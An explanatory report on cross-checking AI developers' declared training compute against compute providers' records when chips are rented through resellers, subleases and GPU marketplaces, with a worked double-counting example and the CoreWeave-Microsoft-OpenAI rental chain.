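# Resellers, subleases and GPU marketplaces: identifying who trained an AI model on rented compute

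## Renting compute and checking who used it

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The total for a given model is its *training compute*, which several governments use to decide which models fall under their rules. The *developer*, the organisation that decides on a training run and controls the resulting model, often rents the chips from a *compute provider*, a company that gives others the use of AI chips, whether or not it owns them. The developer can state how much compute it used, and the provider has a record of who the customer was and how much that customer used. Comparing the developer's statement with the provider's record is a *cross-check*.

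The comparison is fairly easy when a developer signs directly with the company that runs the hardware. But developers often rent through resellers, subtenants or online marketplaces, and the company that runs the chips may then know only the name of the next firm in line. A *rental chain* is the series of contracts between the owner of the chips and the *end user*, the party that runs its work on them.

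### Why developers rent

Developers rent compute mostly to save money and time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points to the up-front cost of data centres that hold tens of thousands of AI chips, and to the economies of scale that favour companies already running them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, which made it impractical for most developers to build their own facilities. Scarcity also leads developers to rent. An executive at Nebius, which rents out AI chips, said that four or five customers are waiting for every cluster it brings online (Haranas and Martin, 2026, *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals*).

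Some developers, including Google and Meta, have their own data centres. Heim and colleagues propose holding them to the same duties, so that no company could avoid those duties by labelling its usage internal. But a cross-check would then lose most of its value, because the same company would write both of the records being compared.

### What a cross-check compares

In Heim and colleagues' version, a developer subject to a reporting rule tells its provider what it ran, for example that it trained several smaller models and no single large one. The provider compares this with the developer's actual usage and flags any mismatch for investigation. The provider doesn't need access to the developer's code or data, because it already bills by the *chip-hour* (one AI chip rented for one hour) and can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations.

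The developer's statement covers one model, however, while the provider's bill covers everything the customer did, including failed runs, experiments and answering users' questions. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the final training run. The bill therefore gives only an upper limit on the size of that run. If a customer never rented enough chip-hours for a large run, it did not carry one out on this provider's chips. If it reported a small run but rented far more than that run required, an investigator has reason to ask questions but can't yet conclude that the report was false. The limit applies to the developer as a whole only if someone has added up the compute from all its suppliers, since leaving any out understates the total.

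Developers have started to offer fuller accounts of their own compute use. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic set out how it would measure its allocation of compute and said it planned to give outside evaluators access to check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want every AI company to log all its GPU-hours by type of work, user and model. They consider the basic form of their scheme too weak against a company that wants to cheat, and estimate that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. All of this information originates with the developer, so a provider's bill is useful as a record that the developer didn't write.

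### The thresholds that make the number matter

The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including those trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. The European Commission has had power to enforce the requirements since August 2026.

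American rule-makers have mostly used 10^26, ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made it the threshold for reporting to the government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, used the same figure to define "controlled models", but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Congress has not put a threshold into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none of which had passed at the start of December 2026.

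Some states also have their own laws. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This complicates a cross-check because a developer can do the later stages months afterwards on another provider's chips. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).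 Its threshold is also 10^26 operations, according to an insurance publisher's guide, IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

The California and New York laws bind only developers. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would also have put duties on compute providers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Accounts differ on how anyone would catch a false figure under California's current law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to disclose and giving public bodies the power to check. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation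 sees no systematic means of checking, and in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) it expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Both descriptions can be true, since public bodies with the power to investigate still need a reason to use it. A compute provider's record that didn't match the developer's figure would give them one.

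Public figures for the compute used to train leading models currently differ widely. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argued that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers. He put it about 100 times below the compute of leading models, which implies roughly 10^27 (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that these included models at the frontier, that laboratories usually keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons, and that Anthropic has recommended a 10^25 threshold since June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*,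 2026). "Most" leaves room for a few much larger models, so Sacks and Anthropic may both be right about different models, but outsiders can't tell.

The lower figure makes it harder to monitor AI through its hardware, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. On the same chips, a run of 10^25 operations needs a tenth of the chip-hours of a run of 10^26, so smaller providers can host it and a middleman needs to find far less capacity to supply it.

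### The companies in between

The largest general cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are called *hyperscalers*. Anthropic, for example, has partnerships with both Amazon and Google. A *neocloud* is a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius lead that market, which passed $25 billion in 2025. Both kinds of company may use a *data-centre landlord*, which supplies the building, power and cooling and may have no access to what runs on the servers. Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company, took on this role in 2024 when it agreed to house CoreWeave's chips.

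A *reseller* buys computing capacity from a provider and sells it on under its own contract. The distributor TD Synnex did this in 2026 with Nvidia GPUs in Nebius's cloud, which its trade partners offer to their own clients. In a *sublease*, a tenant of computing capacity rents some or all of it to someone else, as Microsoft did when it rented capacity from CoreWeave and used it to serve OpenAI. Reselling and subleasing overlap, and companies use the words inconsistently, so a cross-check depends on who signed a contract with whom. A *GPU marketplace* matches many owners of AI chips with short-term renters. Suppliers on Vast.ai, for example, range from data centres to individuals with a few machines.

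These arrangements are neither unusual nor suspicious in themselves. Haranas and Martin, writing for the trade magazine CRN, describe neoclouds courting middlemen with new partner programmes. Chris Campbell of World Wide Technology, an IT services company, told them that renting 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips at $5 an hour for a year comes to about $45 million (the exact figure is $43.8 million), and that 5% of that would be a couple of million dollars for his firm. Nebius's head of partnerships said that even AI companies now want to buy through such partners. A commission doesn't by itself hide the customer, because the partner may only introduce a client, who then signs directly with the neocloud. But if each company in the TD Synnex arrangement contracts only with the next, Nebius's customer records would identify only TD Synnex, which is two steps from the end user.

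A middleman can also sell what the chips produce instead of renting out the chips. Beijing's Approaching.AI raised more than 1 billion yuan within six months on a business of selling AI tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, as Li (2026) reported in *China's top seller of AI compute has emerged without owning the GPUs*. It generates them largely on hardware that belongs to others. Because this involves running finished models rather than training them, a training threshold would not catch it. But the hardware's owner sees one large tenant, which may have thousands of users, and can't tell from chip-hours alone whether that tenant is serving them or training a model.

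### The case for asking providers

*Know-your-customer* (KYC) rules require a business to establish and verify who its customers are, before and while serving them. Banks have had to follow such rules for decades. Microsoft had already suggested something similar for AI when Egan and Heim worked out the idea for compute providers in 2023. The current argument for provider checks comes from their paper and a longer one by Heim and colleagues in 2024.

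Few companies can supply compute on the scale of a frontier model and few customers want it, so a rule with a high threshold would affect a handful of contracts and leave ordinary cloud users alone. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would verify a large customer's identity and its *beneficial owners*, the people or companies that ultimately own or control it. The provider would then track the customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off a customer that crossed the threshold without passing the checks. Heim and colleagues also want providers to keep records, verify what customers report, secure the models in their care and in some cases enforce the rules by refusing service. They judge identity checks likely to be feasible, and compute accounting feasible with data providers already have. A provider cannot at present confirm finer details,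 such as which training data a customer used, without looking at the customer's code or data.

These researchers raise most of the objections themselves. A developer can split its work among providers to stay under a threshold, much as bank customers broke up deposits once banks had to report transactions over $10,000. Providers could catch this by pooling information, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors share. A shell company can conceal the real customer. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule requiring companies to disclose their beneficial owners would help, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025. Strict rules in one country may drive customers to another.

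Intermediaries get much less attention. Egan and Heim briefly suggest that providers investigate "details of sublessors of the compute" where relevant. Heim and colleagues say in a footnote that they focus on the entities that own and operate data centres, and their examples mostly involve a developer dealing directly with its provider. Egan and Heim expected providers to know their large customers anyway, because orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team. Campbell's $45 million example is an order of that size, but the sales team may belong to a company other than the provider. A US proposal of January 2024 on identifying foreign cloud customers did extend to foreign resellers.

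Whether a cross-check can work along a longer chain of companies depends on who holds the records and where the connection between usage data and customer name is lost. One company may have the usage data while another, in a different country, has the customer's name. The point where the connection is lost varies with the kind of intermediary. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether to require reports from the developer, the company that runs the chips, or every firm that signs a contract in between.

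## What each company in a rental chain can record

Every company in a rental chain keeps records so it can send invoices and keep its machines running, but it keeps only the records its own business needs.

### The records and their holders

Seven kinds of record are relevant. A contract names the customer, and the file behind it may include the customer's beneficial owners. Payment records identify the bank account or card used. Invoices state the number of chip-hours billed. Server assignments list which machines a customer had on which dates. Network and power measurements show how hard the machines worked and which of them exchanged data. Login records show who connected, when and from where. Job logs list the programs that ran and how long each ran.

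Which company holds each record depends on the kind of service. In a bare-metal rental, the customer rents whole servers and installs its own software on them. In a managed cloud, the provider keeps some of its own software on the machines and may also schedule the customer's jobs. On a GPU marketplace, the platform usually signs up the renters and takes their payments. The table shows the usual arrangement for each service when no reseller is involved.

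| Record | Bare-metal rental | Managed cloud | GPU marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and beneficial owner | Provider, for its direct customer | Provider, for its direct customer | Platform, to the extent that it checks identity |
| Payment | Provider | Provider | Platform, which pays the machine's owner |
| Chip-hours | Provider | Provider | Platform, and each owner for its own machines |
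| Server assignment | Provider | Provider | Platform and owner |
| Network and power | Provider, from outside the server | Provider, from inside and outside the server | Owner, for its own machines |
| Logins | Provider for the account, customer for the servers | Provider | Platform for the account |
| Job logs | Customer | Provider if it schedules the jobs, otherwise customer | Renter, and the platform in part |

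A reseller takes over the records in the first two rows, while the company running the chips keeps the server assignments and the measurements. Chip-hours appear on both companies' invoices, so they are the obvious quantity for matching the two companies' books, but adding the invoices together counts the same hours twice.

A data-centre landlord is even further removed from whoever trained the model, and may have only its lease with the chips' owner and the building's power readings.

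Heim and colleagues based their inventory of the data providers collect on conversations with the companies and on the privacy policies of six of them, ranging from Amazon and Microsoft to smaller firms such as Lambda and FluidStack. Providers collect most of this data for billing, fraud detection and maintenance. Heim and colleagues also rated how easily a customer could tamper with each kind. A customer could falsify much of the identity information, such as names, addresses and login locations, but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the record of which hardware it rented and for how long. So even with no middleman, a provider's records are better evidence of how much compute a customer used than of who the customer is.

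When a provider rents out bare-metal servers, the customer controls all the software on them, which limits what the provider can measure. The most detailed readings come from inside the chip: how busy its cores are, how fast data moves in and out of its memory, and how many calculations of each type it has performed. Heim and colleagues describe these as difficult for the provider to collect in this case. The provider still controls the network, so it can record traffic between servers, and it can measure the power each one draws. Bare-metal rental is important because large AI developers usually take whole servers for themselves.

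Standard terms of service forbid providers from looking at a customer's code or data except for maintenance or when legally required. *Confidential computing*, in which the chip certifies certain facts about a program without revealing the rest, might eventually let a customer prove what it ran. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose.

### From chip-hours to operations

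Converting chip-hours into operations takes four numbers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose audits of cloud companies' allocation logs and billing records, in which the provider would make this calculation for each customer:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the work achieves. Nvidia's H100 chip has a theoretical top speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. That is about 70 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for about 117 days.

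The invoice supplies the last two terms of the formula and the manufacturer supplies the first. Utilisation is harder to establish. Heim and colleagues distinguish a *theoretical* estimate, which assumes a value for it, from an *empirical* one, which uses measurements from the hardware. A provider that manages the servers can often measure utilisation, but a reseller that only passes on access usually has to assume a figure. Avellar and Grunewald would accept a default value, or an estimate from power consumption, where a provider has no direct measurement.

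The number of operations calculated from chip-hours depends heavily on the assumed chip speed and utilisation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a small language model trained for 370,000 hours on H100s, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 operations, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. That is about 4.9 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, or 49% of a peak speed of 10^15. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, or about 130 million chip-hours. Their lower utilisation explains only part of the gap, because their figures also imply a peak speed of about 6.3 × 10^14, well below 10^15.

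| Conversion used | H100 chip-hours for 10^26 operations | What 70 million chip-hours comes to |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission example | 57 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 40% of 10^15 operations a second | 70 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Heim and colleagues | 130 million | 5.4 × 10^25 |

The same invoice therefore falls above or below a 10^26 threshold depending on how the seller converts chip-hours to operations, even if everyone reports honestly. If two sellers in a chain use different default values, their reports won't match even when their chip-hours do. A regulator could avoid this by collecting raw chip-hours and chip types and doing the conversion itself.

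Chip-hours also overstate use. Cloud companies sell capacity on demand, by the second or the hour, or by reservation for days or months, and a reservation costs the same when the chips sit idle. To set a tighter upper limit on use, Heim and colleagues suggest checking how the servers are connected, since servers that can't communicate with each other can't easily share one large training run. They also suggest that providers estimate the rate of computing as well as the total, because a developer that splits its training across providers may stay under the threshold at each one yet rent chips at a rate that only a very large project needs.

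A rule based on computing rate can also miss large training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order told owners of computing clusters to report any that could exceed 10^20 operations a second. The 25,000 H100s in the example peak at 2.5 × 10^19, a quarter of that, but they can finish a run of 10^26 operations in under four months.

A developer can also calculate its training compute from the number of the model's parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and the number of tokens it was trained on. A provider knows neither number, so it can't use this method alone. Another of the European Commission's examples, as PPC Land gives it, is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six, a common rule of thumb, gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations. If the developer discloses both numbers, anyone can compare the result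 with the chip-hours on the provider's invoice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both this method and the hardware-based one, and lists agreement between them among the ways to verify a declared figure.

Researchers also disagree about what a developer's figure should include. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that contributes directly to the finished model's parameters, with specific exclusions. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to count everything upstream of the final system, including discarded attempts, data preparation and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learned from, but not work done purely to reduce risks to society. They also want developers to report an itemised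 list, with a calculation for each activity. This would make a cross-check much easier, because an auditor could compare the total with the invoices, or compare line by line if the list included dates and providers.

### Telling training from other work

Chip-hours don't distinguish training from *inference* (running a finished model). *Workload classification* means telling the two apart without reading the customer's code. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that it was likely to be feasible for the largest jobs.

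The simplest way to identify a training run is to look only at what the customer ordered. Tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network suggest training. The next step is to look at how the workload behaves. A large training run should keep its chips busy at a fairly constant level, exchange data between servers in regular patterns and have little traffic with the internet. Inference tends to vary more. Interviews with six commercial providers showed that companies often collect such measurements already, to tune their services.

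The evidence for accuracy was thinner. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 classifier that recognised AI jobs of ten designs with 95% accuracy, using measurements from an MIT computing cluster. They point out that researchers in this field had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, so real customers' jobs would be more varied. They also think a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

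Rahman and Tajdari (2026) improved on this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips report once a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They ran 162 jobs on nine models of chip, and their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly labelled about 3% of the other jobs as training, so a provider that tested 1,000 ordinary jobs would flag about 30 by mistake. That is manageable if the provider only questions the customers it flags, but a serious problem if it penalizes them. Accuracy dropped to between 43% and 87% on the hardest of the jobs that the researchers had deliberately disguised. Their largest tests used eight chips, far fewer than 25,000.

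These readings pass through software on the server. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer does not control the operating system. This holds for a managed cloud but not for a bare-metal rental, where the provider would have to rely on readings from a machine the customer controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) starts from the same concern, that current GPUs offer little information an outsider can trust, and looks for signs of heavy use in the chip's response times and memory behavior.

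Other researchers measure from outside the computer. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the power signal while the chip ran 17 open AI models and 25 other kinds of work. From five-second recordings, a classifier could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered before. Training is recognisable partly because each step ends with an update to the model's parameters, which doesn't happen in inference and leaves a distinct mark in the power signal. When the researchers reshaped training to resemble inference, detection became less accurate, but a classifier trained on such attempts recovered most of the loss. The reshaping also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

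A probe on every chip would be costly to install and guard. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a single meter for the whole building could detect training instead. When many chips train one model, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power consumption rise and fall. In simulations, a meter taking at least two readings a second detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Against the most effective disguise tested, it detected at least 87% of runs over a full day, and small-scale tests suggested that this disguise would nearly double the computing needed, or more. However, the study had no recordings from a real facility, and other equipment whose power use varies at a similar rate would also set off the detector.

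The outside methods are useful in a rental chain because they don't depend on the customer, but only the chips' owner or the landlord can let someone attach a meter. A meter on a building can show that some tenant is training a model, but not under which contract, so its readings would have to be compared with the server assignments. A reseller with no hardware can't use any of these methods.

Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI through its hardware, classification works only as long as the two produce different patterns, and those patterns may converge. One reason Erben and colleagues describe is that newer training methods rely heavily on inference-style computation, for example when a model generates the material it then learns from. A classifier could label those hours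 as inference even though a rule such as California's, which includes reinforcement learning, might count them towards the total.

### One training run, four contracts

Suppose developer D trains a model with 10^26 operations, using the 70 million chip-hours worked out above. Company A owns all the chips and leases them to a cloud company, B. B rents 28 million chip-hours (10,000 chips for 117 days) directly to D. It rents the other 42 million (15,000 chips for the same period) to a reseller, C, which rents them on to E. E is an *affiliate* of D, meaning a separate company that D controls. Suppose also that every seller keeps accurate books and reports its sales truthfully.

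| Seller | Buyer | Chip-hours sold | Operations at 40% utilisation | Did the buyer resell? | Who controls the buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 70 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | Yes, all of it | Independent |
| B | D | 28 million | 4 × 10^25 | No | D is the developer |
| B | C | 42 million | 6 × 10^25 | Yes, all of it | Independent |
| C | E | 42 million | 6 × 10^25 | No | D |

A regulator that adds up the third column gets 182 million chip-hours, 2.6 times the actual number. The 28 million hours that went to D were sold twice and the 42 million that went to E were sold three times, and the total counts every sale. The error grows with the number of sales in the chain. Totals in money would be wrong in the same way, and each seller's profit margin would inflate them further.

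If the regulator instead searches the reports for D's name, it finds 28 million chip-hours, or about 4 × 10^25 operations. That is below a 10^26 threshold, so D seems to have had nothing to report. E's total of 6 × 10^25 is below it too. Only B appears to have reached the threshold, and B didn't train anything. A recorded the full total under the wrong name, and C recorded the right customer with only part of the total.

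Two facts from the last two columns repair both errors. The first is who resold. For each company, the regulator subtracts what it sold from what it bought:

- B: 70 million − 28 million − 42 million = 0
- C: 42 million − 42 million = 0
- D: 28 million − 0 = 28 million
- E: 42 million − 0 = 42 million

The sum is now the correct 70 million chip-hours, and B and C are no longer under suspicion. But D and E still look like unrelated customers, each under the threshold. The second fact, that D controls E, is the reason to add their totals together. D's group used 70 million chip-hours, enough for a run of 10^26 operations.

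If every seller reports, the regulator only needs to know who owns E to get the right figure for D, since it can add the sales to D and E. The record of resale becomes essential when a seller doesn't report. Suppose C is in a country whose government requires no reports. The regulator then never learns E's name, and 42 million chip-hours look like C's own use. If B has recorded that C is a reseller, the regulator at least knows that someone else used those hours and that it should ask C who.

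The resale record has to include amounts. If C had resold 30 million hours and used 12 million itself, a "yes" in the column would wrongly suggest that it used none of the 42 million. The difference between what a company bought and what it sold isn't always its own use, because some chips may have been idle. Server measurements could distinguish use from idle time, but in this chain A or B would have them, and C might not.

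A regulator can also avoid double counting by comparing server assignments. If A, B and C each list the machines they rented out and the dates, the regulator can find the same machine in several lists and count it once. No company has to declare that it is a reseller. However, all three need to use the same machine identifiers, such as serial numbers, and a reseller that sells access through its own software may not know which machines its customers used.

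Network measurements might also help link D and E. Heim and colleagues note that traffic between servers suggests they are working on the same job, even when the provider can't tell what the job is. If D's 10,000 chips and E's 15,000 were training one model at the same time, the company running the network could see two supposedly separate customers constantly exchanging data. If the two sets of chips trained the model one after the other, the traffic would be far smaller, perhaps a single transfer of the partly trained model. Either pattern would justify questioning B's customers, although ordinary business partners exchange data too.

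### Affiliates, accounts and several providers

D can end up in this position without hiding anything. Corporate groups routinely sign contracts through different subsidiaries, for tax reasons or because a local company has to be the buyer. A developer may use several suppliers when GPUs are scarce, and different teams in one company may open their own accounts. In every case, adding up usage by customer name is unreliable because one organisation appears under several names, even though each individual record is accurate.

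Casper and colleagues address part of this by defining a developer in a way that can include several legal entities in a formal partnership. They chose this definition to stop companies from avoiding a threshold by splitting the development of one model. Under it, D must include E's compute in its own report. But C and B wouldn't learn this from the definition. C may have no reason to ask who owns E, and B may not know that E exists.

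A seller can find out who owns a customer, but it takes work. Avellar and Grunewald write that chip exporters mostly collect basic documents from their customers, such as a business address, a date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. For high-risk sales, they want exporters to obtain the registration number, the names of directors and the whole ownership structure, including subsidiaries, beneficial owners and each shareholder's percentage. Software can compare the answers with company registers, but its accuracy depends on the underlying data, and they warn that it may fail on complex corporate structures. Heim and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which sometimes commission an intelligence report on the owners of a risky customer. In the example, C would have to make those enquiries about E, and C is probably the smallest seller in the chain.

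Detection is harder when a run's accounts are spread among several companies. Heim and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward for a single provider to detect a run that uses several of its data centres, because it has all the measurements. When a run is split among providers, none of them has all the measurements unless they pool their information, which Avellar and Grunewald also expect compute audits to need. Rahman and Tajdari add that pooling depends on each company recognising training on its own machines. If one of two providers mistakes its half of a run for inference, the combined total will again be too low.

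Heim and colleagues were fairly optimistic that splitting a run across providers to stay below a threshold would be hard. Each new generation of models needs about ten times more compute than the last, they reasoned, so if the threshold were just above current models, a developer would have to spread a next-generation run over more than ten providers to stay below it at each. Few companies can supply that much. But the argument depends on the run being far above the threshold, and the run in the example only just reaches it, so two contracts are enough. Resellers also increase the number of providers without adding data centres, and in the example A owns all 25,000 chips.

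A lower threshold would catch more of these cases. D and E, with about 4 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 operations, would each exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The regulator would still have two partial figures for one model, listed under two customers, and no seller's record would link them. Even if B and C sent their figures to the same database, correctly labelled "D" and "E", the total for D would be wrong until somebody recorded that one company owns the other.

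## Microsoft, CoreWeave and OpenAI: capacity resold by a larger cloud

The largest lawful rental chain on public record ran from the neocloud CoreWeave through Microsoft to OpenAI. Microsoft rented AI chips from CoreWeave while it was also OpenAI's main cloud supplier, and OpenAI's work apparently ran on some of those chips. CoreWeave went public in 2025, so it now has to disclose its most important customers to American investors. Its filings are therefore a good test of how much an operator's records can establish about a developer that hides nothing.

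### What the filings record about Microsoft

CoreWeave began as a cryptocurrency miner and launched its cloud service in 2020. Microsoft signed with it in February 2023 and supplied 35% of its revenue that year, according to notes by the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood. When CoreWeave filed for its share sale, Garfinkle (2025) reported in Fortune that two customers had supplied 77% of its 2024 revenue, including 62% from Microsoft. Microsoft's share rose to about 67% in 2025, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*.

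| Year | CoreWeave's revenue | Microsoft's share | Microsoft's spending (approximate) | Other customers with 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $229 million | 35% | $80 million | Two, with 38% between them |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | 62% | $1.2 billion | One, with 15% |
| 2025 | $5.1 billion | 67% | $3.4 billion | None |

CoreWeave's customer table identifies its other large customers of 2023 and 2024 only by letter, according to *Primary documents*, a wiki that collects extracts from the company's filings.

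These sums are big enough to hide a very large training run. At $5 an hour, the price Chris Campbell quoted for Nvidia's B300 chip, Microsoft's 2025 spending would buy about 680 million chip-hours. The 10^26-operation run worked out earlier took 70 million hours on the older H100, so the compute CoreWeave recorded under Microsoft's name that year could have covered nearly ten such runs. The estimate is rough, because CoreWeave also sells storage and software and its large customers pay prices it doesn't publish.

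CoreWeave's customer figures cover Microsoft but not Microsoft's own customers, so evidence of the link to OpenAI has to come from other sources. Weinberg and Gardizy, in *Microsoft Is a CoreWeave Rival. It's Also a Big Customer*, reported that Microsoft planned to spend about $10 billion between 2023 and the end of the decade to run AI models in CoreWeave's data centres, but they did not tie that figure to OpenAI. Sacra's *Microsoft buys GPUs from CoreWeave* says Microsoft's cloud, Azure, couldn't supply enough GPUs for the demand OpenAI created, so Microsoft bought capacity from CoreWeave to keep ChatGPT and its own Azure OpenAI service running. Sacra is an investment-research firm working from other people's reporting, so its account is weaker evidence than a contract or a filing.

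Two other facts support the same conclusion. BusinessWorld's *OpenAI to tap Google in unprecedented cloud service deal despite AI rivalry* reports that Azure was OpenAI's exclusive data-centre provider until January 2025. Any CoreWeave chips OpenAI used before then would normally have had to come through Microsoft. When OpenAI signed its own contract with CoreWeave in March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was excited to "continue scaling with CoreWeave", according to eWeek's *$11.9B AI Deal*. "Continue" suggests an existing relationship, though Altman didn't describe one.

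On Sacra's account, the capacity Microsoft rented from CoreWeave was used for two kinds of inference. One was ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs, so OpenAI was the end user. The other was Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft product that offers OpenAI's models to businesses, so Microsoft was running a model that another company had trained. It would therefore be badly wrong to attribute all of Microsoft's CoreWeave hours to OpenAI's training. Some of the hours could still have gone to training, since we can't rule that out from a revenue figure.

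### OpenAI becomes a direct customer

In March 2025 CoreWeave (2025) announced a contract worth up to $11.9 billion to supply OpenAI with computing for training and for its services. OpenAI was also to receive $350 million of CoreWeave stock. The two companies expanded the contract by up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September, which CoreWeave said brought the total to about $22.4 billion. CoreWeave said the September addition would provide capacity to train OpenAI's most advanced next-generation models. CoreWeave, which operates the servers, thus publicly identified both the developer and the purpose, which it had not done when reporting its Microsoft figures.

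Under the new contract, CoreWeave would bill OpenAI directly, while the older arrangement with Microsoft stayed in place. CoreWeave called the contract "net new", meaning that it came on top of existing business. It told investors in its prospectus that Microsoft would account for less than half of its committed future revenue once the OpenAI contract was included. The annual report's figures are consistent with this. One customer, presumably Microsoft, held 85% of the $15.1 billion order backlog at the start of 2025, or about $12.8 billion. Adding the $11.55 billion that the prospectus gives for OpenAI would cut that customer's share to about 48%.

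Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue nevertheless grew in 2025. No other customer reached 10%, so CoreWeave earned less than about $510 million directly from OpenAI in a year when OpenAI had committed up to $22.4 billion. CoreWeave says a committed contract generally starts on a fixed date or when it delivers the capacity, and some data centres arrived late that year. The value of a contract is therefore a poor guide to the compute a developer used in any one year. A regulator would need the dates on which servers became available and the hours billed after that.

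The 10% threshold also doesn't separate small users from large ones. At $5 an hour, $510 million buys about 100 million chip-hours, so OpenAI could have carried out a run of 10^26 operations under its direct contract in 2025 without becoming a 10% customer.

### What the OpenAI contract lets CoreWeave learn

CoreWeave filed a redacted copy of its contract with OpenAI with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* covers bare-metal servers, so OpenAI rather than CoreWeave holds the job logs.

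The contract names OpenAI OpCo, LLC as the customer. Affiliates, defined as companies linked by more than 50% of the voting interests, can place their own orders under the same agreement. CoreWeave can therefore add their hours together, which no seller in the four-contract example could do for D and E. The total would still omit any hours an affiliate bought through Microsoft or Google.

OpenAI may not rent out or resell CoreWeave's services unless the two agree on it, so CoreWeave should know about any sublease. However, OpenAI may use the servers to provide services to its own customers. The difference between reselling and serving customers is clear enough with ChatGPT, but it would be much less clear for a cloud company, whose ordinary service is giving other firms the use of computers. If Microsoft's contract has similar wording, Microsoft could supply OpenAI as part of its normal business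 without asking CoreWeave's permission, and nothing in the contract would lead CoreWeave to learn who the user was.

The contract also bars CoreWeave from accessing the data OpenAI stores or processes on the servers, unless the law requires it and CoreWeave has given OpenAI written notice. CoreWeave has neither the duty nor the right to check that data for material subject to particular legal requirements. It may not share OpenAI's confidential information with outsiders without consent, except in response to legal demands. If usage totals count as confidential, CoreWeave could not volunteer them for a cross-check, and a regulator would need the power to demand them.

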